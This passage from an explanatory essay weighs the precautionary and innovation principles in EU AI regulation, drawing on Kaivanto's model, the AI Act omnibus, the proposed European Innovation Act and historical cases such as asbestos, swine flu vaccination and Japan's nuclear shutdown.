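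The larger difficulty for frontier AI is that the regulator needs a probability of harm. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes *R* by a factor of more than 50. With a poor test, that shifts the threshold by four standard deviations, nearly as far as from the first row of the table to the second. People can therefore use the model to identify what they disagree about, but not to settle it, and Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will fight over the numbers.

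The reconciliation also depends partly on how he defines the terms. His weak innovation principle is a decision to let a technology go ahead, defined to parallel the weak precautionary principle. The Commission's version is only advice to consider innovation, and no theorem is needed to reconcile that with precaution. The model is more useful against Castro and McLaughlin, because it shows that a regulator who fully counts forgone benefits may still have good reason to stop a technology before the evidence is complete.

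#### Lessons for regulatory sandboxes

A **regulatory sandbox** is an arrangement in which a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. In Kaivanto's model, this can work because a missed harm does less damage when there are few users and a fixed end date, so the regulator doesn't have to stop the product at once. Both sides also learn about the product, which improves the test. The company might leave the sandbox with approval, a redesigned product or a refusal.

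He thinks this reasoning fails for general-purpose models. A regulator can estimate the consequences of errors for a tool that sorts emergency patients, but not for a model with an open-ended list of uses, some of them malicious. Models also cross borders easily. He therefore concludes that the theory supports sandboxes for particular applications of a frontier model, but not for the model itself.

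That may be slightly too pessimistic, because the restricted release of models with strong cyber abilities in April 2026 limited the possible damage without requiring a list of every use. But restricting release only works while the developer controls access, so it would not help with open-weight models.

Experience with AI sandboxes is limited, and Renda and colleagues find the early cases, including one in Spain, "not very reassuring". Under the AI Act, companies in a sandbox get guidance but no exemption from the law.

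### What has the innovation side won?

The innovation principle's biggest success is the digital omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as a set of "targeted simplification measures", according to the law firm Cooley. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports, six days before most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply.

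The deadline under those rules is now 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, education and credit assessment, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that other high-risk deadlines move to 2028. The main reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had not finished writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The delay still benefits developers, and people who apply for jobs or loans will wait longer for the protection.

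Supporters of an innovation principle did not get everything they wanted from the omnibus. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, it also added prohibitions and shortened the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three. Sandboxes, their favourite instrument, will come later, because member states now have until August 2027 to set them up.

The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment for the omnibus because it considered the changes technical. It instead published a staff paper estimating that this omnibus and a wider one on digital law would together save at least €5 billion by the end of 2029. Renda and colleagues found no reference to Tool #22 in the proposals. The omnibus was the largest victory in AI law for supporters of the innovation principle, but it came about without the procedure they had campaigned for.

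#### Did it change the rules for frontier models?

The changes to the AI Act barely affect the rules for frontier AI. Cooley lists four areas of change: deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, technical clarifications, and procedures and institutions. None of these removes the compute threshold or frontier developers' duties under Article 55, and the Commission's power to enforce those duties began in August 2026 as planned.

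The institutional changes may even bring frontier developers under closer supervision, if the AI Office can hire enough staff. When the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, such as a chatbot, the Office now has a clearer role in supervising the system as well, according to SCL. National authorities remain responsible for some fields, including policing and financial institutions.

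AEI recommended rules for specific applications instead of general rules for the technology. The EU has done almost the opposite, postponing many of its rules for specific applications while keeping its rules for the most capable models.

#### The European Innovation Act

The Commission proposed a European Innovation Act on 9 September 2026, and the proposal is now before Parliament and the Council. In March, negative opinions from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board were holding it up, as Table.Media's *European Innovation Act* (2026) reported.

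The proposal is mainly about money and markets, despite its name. According to ERA Portal Austria (2026), it would create a common framework for valuing intellectual property, a digital marketplace for trading it, and a common procedure for public bodies that buy research and development. In the text that Europalov reproduces, the Commission expects the procurement measures alone to raise companies' profits by €25.92 billion a year, which is more precise than any such forecast can be.

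A separate proposal on regulatory sandboxes covers areas without EU legislation, according to IO+'s *EU's new Innovation Act targets €35bn in startup gains* (2026). It should therefore make little difference to AI, which already has its own sandbox rules. None of the main measures would change the duties of frontier developers or require legislators to weigh innovation against precaution.

Parliament and the Council could still add such a requirement. Before the proposal appeared, EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explained that the Commission had considered basing the Act on Article 114 or on the treaty's article about industrial policy. Under either article, the Act would be ordinary legislation that Parliament and the Council could depart from in their next law, whereas the precautionary principle binds them whenever they legislate on health or the environment. To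 give the innovation principle the same legal status, supporters would have to persuade every member state to amend the treaties, or persuade the Court of Justice to recognise a new general principle, as judges did for precaution in *Artegodan*.

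## How often has precaution been right in the past?

Neither side cites a study that can establish how often precaution has been right. Supporters point to dangers that governments ignored for decades, and critics point to measures that did harm or guarded against dangers that weren't real. Neither set of cases is a representative sample. Together, the cases still show that governments are often slow to act on good evidence, and that stopping a technology can itself kill people.

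### Warnings that governments missed

Supporters rely most on the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covers the history of 14 hazards. Asbestos is the best known of them.

In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. As Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos*, a London doctor told a government inquiry in 1906 about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in one room of an asbestos factory. The inquiry did not check the story and left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

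The first proper health study, in 1930, examined 363 British workers. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years and in none of those who had worked with it for less than four. The government introduced dust controls in 1931 but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. It decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report, and the EU followed a year later. By then researchers expected past exposure to kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the EU over the next 35 years. According to a Dutch estimate, a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

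One reason for the delay was that asbestos takes decades to cause cancer. Lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. By the time researchers could measure the danger, factories had installed better dust controls, so the results described conditions that no longer existed. Researchers would then have needed another 20 years to find out whether the new conditions were safe.

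Asbestos is a less clear example of too little *precaution*. Before 1930 there were credible warnings but no proof, so the failure to act then was a failure of precaution. After 1930 asbestosis was an established danger, and officials failed to enforce the rules against it. That was a failure of ordinary prevention, and a legal principle about uncertainty might not have helped. The link to cancer remained uncertain for longer, and it took until 1964 for most experts to accept that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

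Early action has also proved right in some cases. During the London cholera outbreak of 1854, the physician John Snow found that nearly all of 83 people who had died near Broad Street drank from the same pump, and he persuaded the authorities to remove its handle. The Royal College of Physicians had rejected his theory that dirty water spread cholera, and nobody identified the bacterium in the water for another 30 years. If Snow had been wrong, removing the handle would only have made people walk further for water. The United States banned CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, from aerosol cans in 1977, three years after the first clear warning and several years before anyone discovered the ozone hole.

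These histories cannot show how often warnings are false, because the editors chose only hazards that turned out to be real. Many contributors had also spent their careers on the hazards they wrote about. The editors did ask industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but none of the suggestions held up well enough to include.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency returned to the question in a second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). For a chapter in that volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most from four publications.

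They used a definition from an earlier article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). A case counts as a false alarm only if authorities took regulatory measures against a suspected risk, and if later evidence gives "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four of the 88 cases qualified. Counting the entries in their list gives this breakdown:

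| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

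Swine flu was the only one of the four cases in which the precaution killed people. In January 1976 twelve American soldiers fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the 1918 virus, and one of them died. Three popular theories about the timing of flu epidemics suggested that a pandemic was due. President Ford's advisers voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and about 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people.

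Hansen and Tickner nevertheless think that vaccination was not obviously the wrong decision, given what scientists knew. That is reasonable, because a precaution can be sensible even if the harm never occurs. But Ford could also have followed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, though other officials thought distribution would then take too long.

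Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their evidence does not quite support this. They checked a list of accusations, so they measured how often critics of regulation were right, not how often regulators were. If all 32 unsettled cases had led to regulation and later proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41 per cent of the list. Hansen and Tickner also accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

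More importantly, the definition of a false alarm depends on whether the risk existed, not on whether the measure did more good than harm. An extremely expensive rule against a tiny but real risk would not count as a false alarm, nor would a measure that replaced one danger with a worse one.

### Japan's nuclear shutdown

Critics of precaution have a good example in Japan's nuclear shutdown. After an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, Japan shut down all its other reactors within 14 months. Power companies imported more fossil fuel, and electricity became more expensive.

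Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people in Japan died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes properly. Electricity prices rose by up to 40 per cent in regions that had depended on nuclear power, but by about 10 per cent in regions that had used almost none, so the researchers could compare electricity use and cold-weather deaths across different price rises. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths in the 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. Those cities hold 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

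For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. They conclude that the shutdown caused "more harm than good".

But this is the wrong comparison, because the shutdown could only prevent future accidents. On the study's figures, it would have had to prevent more than three further accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years to avert as many deaths as it caused, which is hardly plausible. Its defenders would have to argue that a much worse accident was possible, perhaps near a large city. Nobody knows how likely that was, so the study's case against the shutdown is strong but not conclusive.

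A second study, He and Tanaka's *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), finds even greater harm from a different cause, the government's campaigns to save electricity. The government set higher targets for regions that had relied more on nuclear power, and asked people to set their air conditioners to 28°C or use fans instead. He and Tanaka estimate that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, mainly in hot weather. They also find that higher prices explain only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use.

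In one study, the harm came from prices and cold winters, and in the other it came from public campaigns and hot summers. Both studies may be right, since they measure different effects, but the size of the harm is uncertain. Officials could have avoided some of it by telling elderly people to keep their air conditioning on and asking offices and factories for larger savings.

Neidell and colleagues define the principle as a rule that activities should not proceed while people do not fully understand the threat. This is close to the strong version. Japan's experience is good evidence against that version but much weaker evidence against the European one, which requires officials to compare the consequences of acting and not acting. Supporters of precaution cite the same disaster in its favour, for example in *Late lessons from Chernobyl, early warnings from Fukushima*, a chapter by Dorfman,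 Fucic and Thomas in the second volume of *Late lessons*.

### Genetically modified crops

Both sides also cite genetically modified crops as support, which the EU restricts more tightly than the United States. Hansen and Tickner put these crops among the unsettled cases. The second volume of *Late lessons* warns, in a passage that The Nature Institute reproduces, that weak standards of risk assessment could make the crops "a late lessons case in the making".

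Critics reply that the restrictions harm people. Their usual example is Golden Rice, a variety engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which can blind or kill children. Its inventors presented it in 2000, but no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021. A Philippine court revoked that approval in 2024, citing the precautionary principle.

Precaution explains at most part of the delay, because breeders also needed years to produce varieties that yielded well in farmers' fields. Estimating the harm the restrictions caused requires assumptions about when the rice would have been ready without them, how many farmers would have planted it, and how many deficient children would have eaten it. Small changes in these assumptions could change the estimate a great deal.

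### Why there is no success rate

When a precautionary measure prevents harm, it also removes the evidence that it was needed. If Britain had banned asbestos in 1906, historians might now describe the ban as an overreaction to one patient's story. CFCs are a partial exception, because atmospheric scientists can calculate what would have happened to the ozone layer if they had not been restricted.

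It is also hard to see what people lose through precaution. The European Environment Agency argues that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of inaction are spread out and come later. This is true when a factory has to buy ventilation equipment, but not when a precautionary measure raises electricity prices and contributes to the death of a pensioner in Osaka, whose death certificate mentions only heart failure.

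Writers then choose from the cases that remain visible, and their sponsors may have an interest in which ones they choose. Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle* complains that advocates select cases to support their arguments. It also discloses that Syngenta, a pesticide manufacturer, invited the university to carry out Garnett and Parsons's comparison of 15 laws and judicial decisions, though the company agreed to full academic freedom.

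To calculate a success rate, researchers would need to list precautionary measures as authorities adopted them, along with warnings that nobody acted on, and follow both groups for decades. Even then, the rate would combine very different kinds of decisions, such as those about pump handles and those about power stations. A regulator would learn more from the cases most similar to the decision at hand.

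### Does any of this apply to AI?

Most of the historical cases involved an identified substance or product, a way to test how it caused harm, and enough time to correct mistakes. Frontier AI risks share these features to different degrees.

| Danger | Is the cause available to study? | Can researchers test how it does harm? | Can people correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Yes, and it does not change | Yes, but over decades | Yes, though exposed people still fall ill |
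| Cyberattacks using AI | Yes, but models change within months | Yes, within days | Mostly |
| Biological weapons made with AI | Yes, but models change within months | Partly, with harmless substitutes | Not once an epidemic has spread |
| Loss of control | Only in weaker models | Partly, in artificial settings | Perhaps not |

Cyberattacks fit the historical pattern best. They resemble cholera more than asbestos, because the damage appears quickly and investigators can often trace it. Regulators who underestimate the danger will therefore probably find out in time to tighten the rules.

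For the AI risks of biological weapons and loss of control, the asbestos case is useful mainly as a warning that evidence can go out of date, which happens much faster with AI. But researchers can test a new model before its release, whereas nobody could observe a worker's cancer in advance.

The historical record is least helpful on human extinction. Every case in *Late lessons* left enough people alive to learn from it, and no one could have recorded a disaster that killed everyone. The absence of such disasters from the record is therefore weak evidence that they cannot happen. For the same reason, no past success of precaution shows that it would work against one.

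The false alarms are also relevant to AI. In 1976, experts agreed on a swine flu forecast that was supported by a real virus and several theories, but they were wrong. Forecasts about superintelligence have less to support them. Japan's nuclear shutdown shows the danger of suddenly withdrawing something people depend on, and recalling an AI model that hospitals already use could cause similar harm.

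#### The RECIPES project

An EU-funded project, RECIPES, has studied precaution in AI directly. It began in January 2019 with eleven organisations from seven countries, and its case studies included genetically modified organisms, glyphosate and AI in healthcare. The AI study dealt with clinical decision support systems, which, for example, warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations or suggest a treatment.

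The RECIPES factsheet on the study concludes that the precautionary principle may apply to clinical decision support systems, but "only in specific circumstances". According to the factsheet, precaution suits many cases better than prevention because it is hard to say exactly what could go wrong or how likely that is. The systems can behave unpredictably, hospitals are complicated, and people disagree about what makes a medical decision good. The suggested measures include limiting the procedures for which doctors may use a system and requiring human oversight of important decisions. The Rathenau Instituut's *The precautionary principle and clinical decision support systems in healthcare* goes further and calls a ban, possibly a temporary one, "a logical consequence" in some cases.

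The Ecologic Institute reports that the project's comparison of its case studies also found positive effects of precaution on innovation. CORDIS's *New guidance to help drive responsible innovation* adds that discussions with stakeholders suggested the two are not fundamentally opposed. Nine case studies and a series of discussions cannot establish how large such effects are or how often they occur.

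The healthcare study has limited relevance to frontier AI, because a decision support system has a known purpose, trained users and a hospital that can switch it off. Its typical failures are also familiar. For example, an American algorithm gave Black patients less access to care than equally ill white patients. Researchers discovered that bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records, which they could do only because the algorithm was already in use.
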